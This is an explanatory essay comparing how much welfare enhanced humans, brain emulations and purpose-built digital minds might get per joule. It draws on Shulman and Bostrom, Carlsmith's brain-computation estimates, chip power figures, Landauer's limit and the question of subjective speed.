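# Welfare per unit of energy: enhanced human minds compared with minds designed from scratch

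## What is being compared, and in what units

Welfare efficiency is the amount of welfare a mind gets from a given quantity of a resource, such as a joule of energy or a kilogram of matter. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Some philosophers argue that a digital mind, meaning one that runs on a computer, could get far more welfare from the same energy than a human does, even one greatly improved by medicine or whose brain had been copied into software. If they are right, a future full of human-like minds would contain much less welfare than its resources allow. Nobody has measured the welfare efficiency of a digital mind. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, describes such minds as "largely hypothetical" for now, so proponents of the argument estimate separate factors and multiply them.

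### The four candidates

The baseline is a human being of the present day, unimproved. Four other kinds of mind stand against it.

An *enhanced human* is a living person whom doctors have biologically altered to improve mood, health or ability. The philosopher David Pearce, who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, hopes people will live on "gradients of bliss", with moods that still rise and fall but never fall into misery. An enhanced human still has a human body, which needs food.

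An *emulation*, or upload, is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a system's behaviour, from simulation, which needs to match only the behaviour. It gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it had none. Human emulations are a long way off. The report describes computer models that reproduce some behaviours of a worm and some known circuit activity of a fruit fly. Runs that approach the scale of a human brain use simplified neurons and test little beyond whether the hardware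 can handle the computation. After the Janelia research campus released a wiring map of a male fruit fly's nervous system in 2026, videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread widely. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

An *edited emulation* is an emulation that engineers have changed to feel better or need less computation, but that is still recognisably the same kind of mind. They might reduce its capacity for pain or remove the parts that regulated a body it no longer has.

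A *purpose-built mind* is a digital mind designed from scratch, without a human brain as the template. The line between purpose-built minds and edited emulations is blurry, because an emulation can be edited until little of the original brain's design remains. An AI system that learned from human writing, if it is a mind at all, is purpose-built however human it sounds, for the same reason that the diary model is not an emulation.

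*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters. The respondents judged brain simulations the type of digital mind most likely to be capable of subjective experience, but expected machine-learning systems to develop that capacity first and brain simulations last. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already take digital minds seriously.

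### Three accounts of welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the usual division of theories about what makes a life go well into three kinds. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whatever the person feels about them. Pleasure is often on the list too.

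The choice of welfare theory can settle the comparison. Shiller considers digital minds that have strong desires but few or no conscious experiences. A hedonist finds almost no welfare in them, but a desire theorist who does not require consciousness might find a great deal in the same machines using the same power.

### From the utility monster to hedonium

The argument descends from an objection to utilitarianism, the view that one ought to bring about the greatest total welfare. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to them. Nozick considered this absurd and therefore a reason to reject the theory.

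Derek Parfit replied to the utility monster objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and repeated the reply in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004). He argued that for the monster to outweigh all of humanity, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. Nobody can imagine such a life even dimly, so nobody can use it to test a moral principle. But Parfit thought a large enough population could be a utility monster that people can imagine. He described a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes", but whose total welfare exceeds that of ten billion very happy people. He added that limited resources would rule out such a population in practice, but thought the case could still be used as a test. How many lives a given stock of resources can support is a question about efficiency.

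Carl Shulman made the comparison in terms of energy in a March 2012 blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* He first considered very efficient computers running emulations of animal nervous systems, then hardware that does nothing except produce as much pleasure as possible per joule. He asked whether the best pleasure machine and the best pain machine would yield equal amounts per joule, and his default guess was that they would. According to the *Hedonium* entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, the post introduced the word *hedonium* for matter arranged to produce the most pleasure, and *dolorium* for the counterpart for pain. An older word, *utilitronium*, already had a wiki page on LessWrong, another discussion site, in 2010. Some writers use it more broadly, for matter that yields the most of whatever has value.

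Shulman then wrote a longer treatment with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a draft that became a book chapter in 2021, drop the word "monster" as pejorative and speak instead of a *super-beneficiary*, a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own wellbeing. They list nine paths by which a digital mind might become one:

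1. reproductive capacity: software copies itself as fast as hardware becomes available;
2. cost of living: a digital mind may need fewer resources for the same standard of life;
3. subjective speed: more hours of experience fit into each hour on the clock;
4. hedonic skew: more of those hours fall in the pleasant part of the range that humans already know;
5. hedonic range: some pleasures may lie beyond anything a human brain can reach;
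6. inexpensive preferences: a mind could have wants that cost next to nothing to satisfy;
7. preference strength: it could want things more strongly than any human does;
8. objective list goods and flourishing: knowledge, friendship or virtue could exceed the human range;
9. mind scale: the most efficient mind may be much larger or smaller than a human one.

Shulman and Bostrom call the case "fairly robust" because one path would be enough. That is right for their claim, which compares digital minds with biological humans. But not all nine items on their list are advantages of purpose-built minds over emulations, because an emulation is also software and could copy itself, run fast and have a low cost of living. In a footnote to their opening picture of lives without pain or disease and full of happiness and understanding, Shulman and Bostrom concede that enhanced or uploaded people could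 have some of these goods, at least in part. They do not estimate how much advantage design alone would give once every candidate that can move to a computer has done so.

The meaning of "super-beneficiary" has also shifted since. Caviola and Saad asked respondents about digital minds with more than 1,000 times the *welfare capacity* of a typical human, meaning how much welfare, good or bad, a being can have. A mind could meet that threshold and still have less welfare capacity per unit of energy than a human if it used 10,000 times the energy.

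### The formula

Efficiency needs three quantities:

**welfare efficiency = (welfare per subjective hour × subjective hours per clock hour) ÷ energy used per clock hour**

A subjective hour is an hour as the mind lives it, whatever the clock on the wall shows. For a waking human the two coincide, so the second quantity is 1. The first is also 1, by stipulation: the average hour of a present-day human serves as the unit. For the third, an adult burns roughly 2,100 kilocalories a day, a measured figure that comes to about 100 watts, or 0.1 kilowatt-hours in each hour. Hence

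(1 × 1) ÷ 0.1 kWh = 10 units of welfare per kilowatt-hour,

or about 2.8 units per million joules. The calculation treats every hour as a waking one. A person who sleeps eight hours in twenty-four, and whose sleep counts for nothing, scores 6.7. It also counts food alone and leaves out the energy that goes into farming, heating and travel.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a hypothetical case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of life in total. If those minds live at human speed and their hours are as good as human hours, they score 1,200 units per kilowatt-hour.

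Most of the nine paths have an obvious place in the formula. A lower cost of living reduces the energy term. Speed raises the number of subjective hours, and usually the energy as well. Skew, range, preferences and objective goods affect welfare per subjective hour, each under the accounts of welfare that recognise it. Mind scale changes both welfare and energy. Reproductive capacity has no place in the formula, because faster copying changes how soon minds take up the available energy but not how much welfare each joule then yields.

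The difficulty is defining a unit of welfare. Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman's post, asks what a unit of pleasure is. Someone who wanted to know whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient could not count "fearons" and "pridons" per joule without first explaining what those units were. One proposal is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure that a subject can detect. Knutsson objects that a device built to accumulate such differences could score very high without seeming to enjoy anything much. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents similarly doubted whether "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything.

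This is a good objection to the first term, but it barely affects the speed term and doesn't affect the energy term at all. Setting the human hour at 1 fixes a scale for humans, and perhaps for emulations that closely resemble them, but it gives no rule for placing an hour of a very differently built mind on that scale. Until someone supplies one, any number assigned to that hour is an assumption.

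A smaller difficulty is how to count subjects. Shiller points out that one AI model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. A clock hour contains a hundred subjective hours if each friend is a separate subject, but perhaps only one if a single subject is behind them all.

### Joules, kilograms, dollars and years

The formula divides by energy, and dividing by something else would change the ranking of minds. Suppose two computers each run one mind whose subjective hours are exactly as good as a human's. Both machines weigh 700 kilograms. The slow one runs at human speed and draws 10 watts, while the fast one runs a thousand times faster and draws 100,000 watts. The human weighs 70 kilograms and draws 100 watts. The figures for the machines are assumptions for illustration.

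| Welfare relative to the human | Per joule | Per kilogram, over the same period | Per mind, per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow machine | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fast machine | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

The slow machine produces much more welfare per joule than the fast machine or the human, which are tied. It produces the least per kilogram. Someone who measures welfare per calendar year, perhaps because they want a long life before some deadline, will care only about speed.

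Welfare per dollar is a different measure, because a price includes the cost of making a mind as well as running it. Knutsson notes that Shulman's comparison leaves out the cost and difficulty of producing the optimised hardware and its software. A design might produce a great deal of welfare per joule but be so expensive to develop that for decades a dollar would buy more welfare elsewhere. Energy is the better unit for long-run questions, mainly because prices change over time and a joule does not. For a government or charity deciding how to spend this year's budget, dollars are more useful.

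### Keeping humans, and filling the future with them

The energy needed to sustain existing humans is easily confused with the energy needed to fill the future with human-like minds.

Supporting the existing population takes a limited amount of energy. Eight billion people at 100 watts each use about 800 gigawatts of food energy, a figure derived from the measured one above. Their full standard of living may take many times that, but the total stops growing when the population does. The welfare lost by creating human-like minds instead of more efficient ones has no such limit, because it grows with every joule anyone captures. Assume that purpose-built minds are ten times as efficient as human-like ones. A civilisation that used all its energy on human-like minds would then forgo nine-tenths of the welfare it could produce, however large it grew. If it were large enough, it could look after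 eight billion humans with a tiny share of its energy. A high efficiency ratio is therefore a strong argument against using all energy on human-like minds, but a rather weak one against supporting the people who already exist.

The moral considerations differ too. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the view, which they trace to Jan Narveson, that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, nobody is worse off when a future contains fewer or less happy minds than it might have, because the missing minds never exist, while people alive now keep their full moral claim. Most philosophers reject the strict version, partly because it would remove any moral reason to protect future generations from climate change.

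Pearce's preference for enhancement is also relevant mainly to the first question. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019) suggests that utilitronium appeals to almost no one partly because people think undifferentiated bliss made from their matter would not be them. Raising a person's usual level of happiness, by contrast, seems to preserve most of their values, memories and preferences. This gives existing people a reason to refuse conversion, but it has no obvious bearing on a mind built from new materials, which has no earlier self to lose.

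## Energy and matter needed to run each kind of mind

Energy is the easiest term in the formula to check, because people have measured how much a human uses and chip makers publish how much their machines use. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the cost of living in two paragraphs and expect hardware to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, objects that they offer little argument for this and cite no source. The only support Mathers finds is an implicit appeal to Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing. Mathers adds that effective altruists writing about the future often assume digital minds will be cheap to run, and that it might be good to check the evidence.

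### What a human uses

A human brain's measured power use is about 20 watts. The whole body uses about 100 watts, the figure used to calculate the human score of 10 units of welfare per kilowatt-hour. The economy uses far more per person. The world uses about 650 exajoules (650 × 10¹⁸ joules) of primary energy a year, which is energy as it comes from fuel, wind or sunlight, before power stations and engines convert it. Divided among 8.2 billion people and the 31.6 million seconds in a year, that is about 2,500 watts each. The average American uses three or four times as much.

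The human score varies by a factor of 125 depending on which energy use is counted. An hour of ordinary human life scores 50 units of welfare per kilowatt-hour if only the brain's energy use counts, 10 if the whole body's counts, and 0.4 if the person's share of the economy's counts. A digital mind could therefore score lower than a human on one accounting and much higher on another.

Each boundary suits a different comparison. The brain figure is useful for comparing neurons with transistors, but it understates the energy a human life needs, because a brain can't live without a body. The body figure gives the energy in the food that one more person eats. The economy figure covers everything people use energy for, including much that adds little to anyone's welfare. Digital minds would need an economy too, with chip factories, power lines and repair crews. A fair comparison includes the same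 kinds of thing on both sides. A data centre's total power draw, which includes cooling and networking, is closest to the body figure, since both cover the thinking part and whatever keeps it running.

Enhancement barely changes any of this, since an enhanced human still has to eat and keep warm.

### How much computation a mind needs

The energy and matter a digital mind needs depend first on how much computation it requires. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating this for the human brain. He measures computation in floating-point operations, each a single addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers. The first method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. The second starts with a part whose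 function machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. The third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. The fourth, which he discusses only briefly, looks at how much information travels between parts of the brain.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the first method, which suggests that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough. Rough arithmetic gives the same range. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each synapse passes a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and modelling a signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10 per cent. He acknowledges that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and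 that the people he interviewed may lean towards low numbers.

These figures are estimates of the computing power that would be enough to match the brain at tasks, given the right software. The true minimum could be lower, because the brain's way of doing something may not be the most efficient. It could also be irrelevant to welfare, since a program might match a person at every task and feel nothing. Treating 10¹⁵ operations a second as the requirement for human-like experience is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable place to start.

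Emulating a brain is harder than matching its performance, because an emulation must also reproduce the brain's internal causes, and nobody knows how much detail that takes. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second for a human brain. In their 2025 review, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirement "radically uncertain" and describe how it rises with the level of detail. The simplest model of a spiking neuron treats its membrane as a leaky store of charge that fires at a threshold, and takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. A model that tracks the opening and closing of ion channels takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Splitting the neuron into segments, to follow signals along its branches, takes more still. Simulating individual atoms takes so much computation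 that even powerful machines manage only a few microseconds of activity and cannot simulate a single neuron.

Synapses often account for most of the computation in a brain simulation because there are so many of them. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse at fixed steps, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. With 10¹⁴ synapses, even one operation per update comes to 10¹⁸ operations a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. If each synapse receives one signal a second, the program makes a ten-thousandth as many synapse updates. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this method to reduce computation by several orders of magnitude for every organism they consider, but they note that the reduction is smaller in dense networks with a lot of activity, and that detailed neuron models are hard to adapt to the method.

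Even the more complex scenario, with five segments per neuron and synapses whose strength varies from moment to moment, omits hormone-like signalling, the brain's non-neuronal cells and long-term changes in synapses. An emulation built this way could not form new memories, which would be a serious defect in something meant to carry on a person's life, and fixing it would take more energy. Some researchers think an emulation would also need a simulated version of the original person's hormones and metabolism to keep its temperament, while others think a generic virtual body would do.

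### The bill on a 2026 chip

The second number is how much arithmetic a joule buys. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, lists the specifications of a 100-megawatt data centre built from its Vera Rubin machines, which are now in full production. The site holds 40,000 Rubin chips and performs 160 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, numbers that the chip stores in sixteen binary digits. Hence

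(160 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) ÷ (100 × 10⁶ watts) = 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule.

At Carlsmith's central estimate, a mind would then need

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹²) = 625 watts.

Less precise arithmetic uses less energy. With 4-bit numbers, the same site reaches 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, or 2 × 10¹³ per joule, which reduces the power the mind needs to 50 watts. The 4-bit figure is a "sparse" specification, meaning it includes multiplications that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero.

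| Operations per second | Where the figure comes from | Power, 16-bit | Power, sparse 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 6 W | 0.5 W |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's centre | 625 W | 50 W |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of Carlsmith's range | 63 kW | 5 kW |
| 10¹⁸ | Emulation with fixed time steps, one operation per update | 625 kW | 50 kW |
| 10³⁰ | Top of the 2008 roadmap | 6 × 10¹⁷ W | 5 × 10¹⁶ W |

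The efficiencies come from the manufacturer, and the computation figures are estimates. Dividing computation by efficiency gives the watts. The last row is included for scale, and its 6 × 10¹⁷ watts is more than three times the power of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

On the central 16-bit figure, a digital mind uses 31 times as much power as a brain, six times as much as a body, and a quarter of a person's share of the world economy's energy use. The last comparison understates the digital mind's energy use because its 625 watts are electricity. A coal or gas power station burns about 2.5 joules of fuel for each joule of electricity, so the mind would need about 1,600 watts of primary energy. Real programs also do not sustain a chip's peak speed. If the mind's software kept the chip at 40 per cent of its peak while the site drew full power, it would need 3,900 watts, more than the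 human's 2,500. With 4-bit arithmetic at full speed, the digital mind would use half as much power as a human body. AI companies already run language models at 4 bits, but it is unknown whether an emulation would still work with such coarse rounding. Zanichelli and colleagues use 16-bit operations and 32-bit memory in their estimates.

On current hardware, a digital mind of about human ability would use roughly as much energy as a human. Uncertainty about how much computation it needs could alone make that estimate a hundred times too high or too low.

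Shiller estimates that the energy efficiency of chips improves by about 40 per cent a year. If that continued, a mind running 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits would match the body's 100 watts after five or six years and the brain's 20 watts after about ten. But much of the recent gain has come from lower precision. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives the power of a Rubin chip, without the rest of the site, as roughly 1.8 kilowatts, which implies 2.2 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Shiller's table lists NVIDIA's older H100 at 2.9 × 10¹². The H100 was not actually more efficient, since its figure is a sparse one and Rubin's is not, but the comparison makes a gain of 40 per cent a year at 16 bits unlikely. Gains are much larger for language models, which tolerate low precision. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as much text per megawatt as from the previous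 generation.

### What matter limits

The available energy limits how much thinking can ever take place. Matter limits how many minds can exist at one time, because storing each mind's state takes matter. For emulations on present machines, memory is a much tighter limit than arithmetic capacity.

The 2008 roadmap put the storage for a human emulation at 5 × 10¹⁵ bits (625 terabytes) or more. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one such emulation takes about 2,200 chips, although a quarter of one chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The 100-megawatt site has enough processing power for 160,000 minds that each need 10¹⁵ operations a second, but its 12 petabytes of fast memory would hold only 19 emulations, and all its memory combined would hold 67. At 67 emulations to a site, each uses 1.5 megawatts. A computer built for emulation would have far more memory for each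 processor, which would avoid most of that waste.

Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran short of memory when simulating a brain. Storing all the synaptic strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which Izhikevich did not have, so the program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Memory speed has since fallen further behind processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has improved about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips read memory has improved 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. A human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues in 2024 used 14,000 chips. At an assumed 500 watts each, they would have drawn 7 megawatts, as much as 70,000 human bodies, even though the simulated neurons were simplified.

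A mind designed from scratch could need much less memory than an emulation. AI companies keep one copy of a language model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and use it to serve many conversations at once, so each conversation needs only a little memory of its own. Emulations of different people could not share memory this way, because each person's synapses are different. Copies of one emulation might share their common structure, at least until their experiences made them different. Sharing memory is one of the few ways to save energy that depend on a digital mind's design, though it again raises the question of how to count subjects.

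Matter also limits how fast a population can grow. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in December for the Korean outlet iNews24 that more than 1,000 racks of Vera Rubin machines ship each month. Each rack holds 72 chips, so a month's shipments can do about 2.9 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations a second. That is enough for 290,000 minds at Carlsmith's central figure, compared with about 11 million humans born each month.

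Shiller's study uses such figures to forecast the number of digital minds. It defines these as AI systems that show enough of five traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything. The main uncertainty is how much computation each one needs. Shiller assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole human brain, following Carlsmith, and 10¹⁴ for the parts of the brain most involved in thought. For language models, Shiller assumes two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) and treats 100 tokens as a second of mental life. Llama-2 7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, then needs 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second. The study lists the much larger Llama-3 405B at 8 × 10¹⁴, but the formula gives 8 × 10¹³, so that entry is ten times too high. The error does not affect the headline forecast, which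 uses only the small model and the whole brain.

Shiller forecasts the number of digital minds by multiplying the world's AI computing capacity by the share used to run them, then dividing by the computation each one needs. In the moderate scenario, capacity reaches about 3 × 10²⁵ operations a second by 2050. If 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of capacity runs digital minds, the world could run between 60,000 and 400 million of them at once in 2030 and between 3 million and 20 billion in 2050. Shiller's other approach estimates demand for particular products, such as virtual friends and robot workers, and gives a median of 4.8 million minds in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050.

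Shiller does not expect electricity to be the main constraint, but the moderate scenario depends heavily on better chips. At the 16-bit efficiency of a Vera Rubin site, 3 × 10²⁵ operations a second would draw about 20 terawatts, the rate at which the whole world now uses energy. The digital minds would use only a small share of this, at most 20 gigawatts, but they would depend on an industry that could not exist at that size without large gains in efficiency.

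### The physical floor

How far could the energy bill fall? Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, gave the basic answer in 1961. Erasing a bit takes a memory cell that could have been in either of two states and forces it into one. The cell's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), and because total entropy cannot fall, at least that much must leave as heat. At temperature T the minimum energy is therefore

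**E = kT ln 2 per bit erased.**

The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, about room temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space today, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, a hundred times less.

Brains and chips both use far more energy per operation than the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each, about 7 million times that minimum at 300 kelvin. A Vera Rubin site uses 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, about 220 million times the minimum. At 3 kelvin the minimum is a hundred times lower, so both ratios are a hundred times larger. These ratios overstate the room for improvement, however, because an ordinary processor erases many bits in one multiplication.

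Carlsmith uses the same principle to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020) summarises his discussion with Kaplan, a physicist, about how to apply it to the brain. At body temperature, 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, so the brain cannot perform more operations than that if each one requires at least one erasure. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is probably below this bound, but he does not regard the argument as airtight.

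Ordinary electronics could not reach Landauer's limit, because heat would flip bits too often. The chance that heat flips a bit held by an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half when the barrier is kT ln 2. A machine doing 10¹⁸ switches a second would need to lower that chance to 1 in 10²⁵ to run for months without a mistake. This requires a barrier of about 58 kT, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature. Suppose each arithmetic operation involves 1,000 switches, and each switch loses that energy as heat. A mind of 10¹⁵ operations a second would then use 0.24 watts, so conventional chips could one day run it on about a four-hundredth of a human body's power.

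Reversible computing could use even less energy, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer does not have to erase much. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and gives out one. If the output is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it, so the gate has destroyed information. A reversible gate passes on enough extra bits to reconstruct its inputs, but these bits pile up. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a machine can clear them without erasing them by copying out its answer and then running the whole calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its blank starting state. The machine then has to erase information only when it overwrites old results or corrects errors.

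A reversible computer needs more memory to hold intermediate results, and it uses part of its time undoing its own work. It must also run slowly, because the heat it loses in each step rises with speed. Reversible computing therefore uses more matter and time to save energy, which is worthwhile for a civilisation with plenty of both. No one has built a reversible machine that competes with ordinary chips.

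The other way to lower Landauer's limit is to reduce the temperature, T. Refrigeration on Earth doesn't help, because pumping one joule of heat from 3 kelvin up to 300 takes at least 99 joules of work, which cancels the saving. The computer has to be somewhere that is already cold, where it is hard to shed heat. A surface at 3 kelvin, facing a sky at 2.7, sheds only about 1.5 millionths of a watt per square metre. A mind running 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 1,000 erasures per operation at exactly Landauer's limit, would give off 29 millionths of a watt and need 20 square metres of radiator. A mind at room temperature can lose its heat from a far smaller surface, so the colder mind again saves energy by using more matter.

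In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that, because the universe is still cooling, advanced civilisations might store resources now and compute in the far future, when the same energy would allow about 10³⁰ times as many bit erasures. They offered this as an explanation of why astronomers see no aliens. Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that a computer need not dump its entropy into the background sky, as the proposal requires. The present universe contains enormous amounts of matter that is not yet at maximum entropy, and this matter can absorb one bit of disorder for each bit erased. That ratio does not improve with time, so a civilisation using it would gain nothing by waiting. This seems right in principle, but a civilisation with no practical way to use such matter would have to radiate its heat to the sky, and would still do better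 by waiting.

A colder sky and reversible logic would both improve the computers that run designed minds and emulations, so they don't favour designed minds over emulations. They do nothing for an enhanced human, whose cells have to stay near 310 kelvin.

### Is digital subsistence cheaper?

In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical case, ten digital minds live for a year on the energy one human uses in a month, so each must run on 1/120 of a human's power. How demanding that is depends on which energy uses are counted, as the table shows for a mind that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic.

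| Human power | Allowance per digital mind | Computation that buys today | Improvement needed in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 W (brain) | 0.17 W | 2.7 × 10¹¹ per second | 3,750 times |
| 100 W (body) | 0.83 W | 1.3 × 10¹² per second | 750 times |
| 2,500 W (economy) | 21 W | 3.3 × 10¹³ per second | 30 times |

Measured at the body boundary, today's allowance provides almost exactly the computation that Shiller assigns to Llama-2 7B. The example therefore already holds for a mind that needs no more computation than a small language model, but on today's chips it fails by a wide margin for a mind that needs as much as Carlsmith's central estimate.

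Mathers is therefore right about the state of the argument. Moore's law alone does not establish the conclusion, because running a mind on present hardware would take more power than a whole human body uses. The claim also needs an estimate of how much computation a mind requires, which Shulman and Bostrom's passage does not give. The claim holds up fairly well as a forecast, though. Efficiency gains of 40 per cent a year would deliver the 750-fold improvement in about 20 years, and physics does not rule it out, since the conventional floor of 0.24 watts is below the 0.83-watt allowance. It is much less certain that engineers can sustain the trend for that long.

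Shulman and Bostrom speak of income, so the test should also be done in dollars. Shiller estimates that buyers spent roughly $100 billion on leading AI chips in 2025, for a combined capacity of about 10²² operations a second, and prices electricity at about $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Hardware for a mind of 10¹⁵ operations a second then costs about $10,000, or $1,250 to $2,000 a year over a working life of five to eight years. Electricity adds $1,100 a year. The total, roughly $2,400 to $3,100 a year before buildings and staff, is more than twice the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, but a small fraction of the cost of a comfortable life in a rich country. If a digital mind could have equivalent comfort in virtual form, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, it would already be cheaper to support than a human living in such comfort, provided that the software existed.

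An emulation running at 10¹⁸ operations a second would need at least 240 watts on conventional electronics, more than twice the power of the body it replaces. To run it on less energy than a human gets from food, engineers would need event-driven software, fewer switches per operation, or reversible or cold hardware that nobody has yet built. A purpose-built mind would run on the same chips as an emulation, so its energy advantage would come from needing fewer operations and less memory for each hour of life. If a designed mind needed 10¹⁵ operations a second and an emulation needed 10¹⁸, the advantage would be a thousandfold, but both numbers are assumptions.

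## Speed of thought and what it adds

A waking human lives one subjective hour in each clock hour. Shulman and Bostrom think that a digital mind with humanlike abilities could probably live thousands of subjective hours in that time, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective year takes less than nine hours. At a million times, an eighty-year life takes 42 minutes.

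Their case rests on two facts about hardware. Chips tick billions of times a second, millions of times as often as neurons fire, and signals move faster through circuits than along nerves. The economist Robin Hanson gives more detailed figures in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a future economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". In the chapter *Scales*, he writes that signals travel at 0.5 to 120 metres a second in nerve fibres and at about half the speed of light in circuit boards, which is one million to 300 million times faster. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second.

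### Why clock rate does not settle the speed of a mind

A chip needs many clock cycles to simulate one firing of a neuron. Hanson gives the example of a program that does this in 10,000 cycles of the fastest known circuits. An emulation built on it would run about a million times faster than a brain, and he considers that feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

The example works only if every neuron has its own circuitry, and on present chips neurons would have to share. A chip with a million arithmetic units, each finishing one operation per cycle at a billion cycles a second, performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that runs one mind at human speed. The chip's clock is much faster than a neuron, but the mind runs no faster than a brain because the brain's 10¹⁴ or more synapses all work at once, while each arithmetic unit has to do the work of at least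 100 million of them in turn.

A mind a thousand times faster would need a thousand such chips, or about 250 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, and they would have to exchange results quickly. A nerve signal moving at 10 metres a second crosses 10 centimetres of brain in 10 milliseconds. At a thousand times human speed, the equivalent signal has only 10 microseconds, but it can travel 1.5 kilometres through a circuit in that time, so the machine can fill a building. At a million times human speed, it can travel only 1.5 metres, and about 250,000 Rubin chips, drawing about 625 megawatts with their cooling, would have to fit within that distance. Speeds thousands of times faster than a human's therefore look possible with hardware like today's, but a million times faster would take much smaller and cooler machines.

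Memory is a further limit. *GreenLLM* (Liu, Zapater and colleagues, 2025) ran a language model on NVIDIA's older A100 chips at clock rates from 210 to 1,410 megahertz. While the model wrote its answers, raising the clock beyond a certain point barely shortened the time per word, because the arithmetic units spent more of their time waiting for data. An emulation has far more memory to read than that model did, so it might reach this limit at a lower clock rate.

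### What a faster mind gets from a joule

Let *w* be welfare per subjective hour, *s* the speed relative to a human, and *P* the energy the mind uses per clock hour at human speed. If a mind at speed *s* does *s* times as much computing in each clock hour, and so uses *s* times as much energy, then

**welfare efficiency = (w × s) ÷ (P × s) = w ÷ P.**

Speed does not change welfare per unit of energy, because a mind running at double speed experiences twice as much subjective time in each clock hour and uses twice the energy.

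Hanson's estimates support this as a first approximation. He expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. This is because brains work in parallel, so an engineer can double the speed by spreading the work over twice as many processors. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost stays proportional the "top cheap" speed. Shulman and Bostrom rely on his estimate and add that each further increase costs more as speeds approach the limits of the technology.

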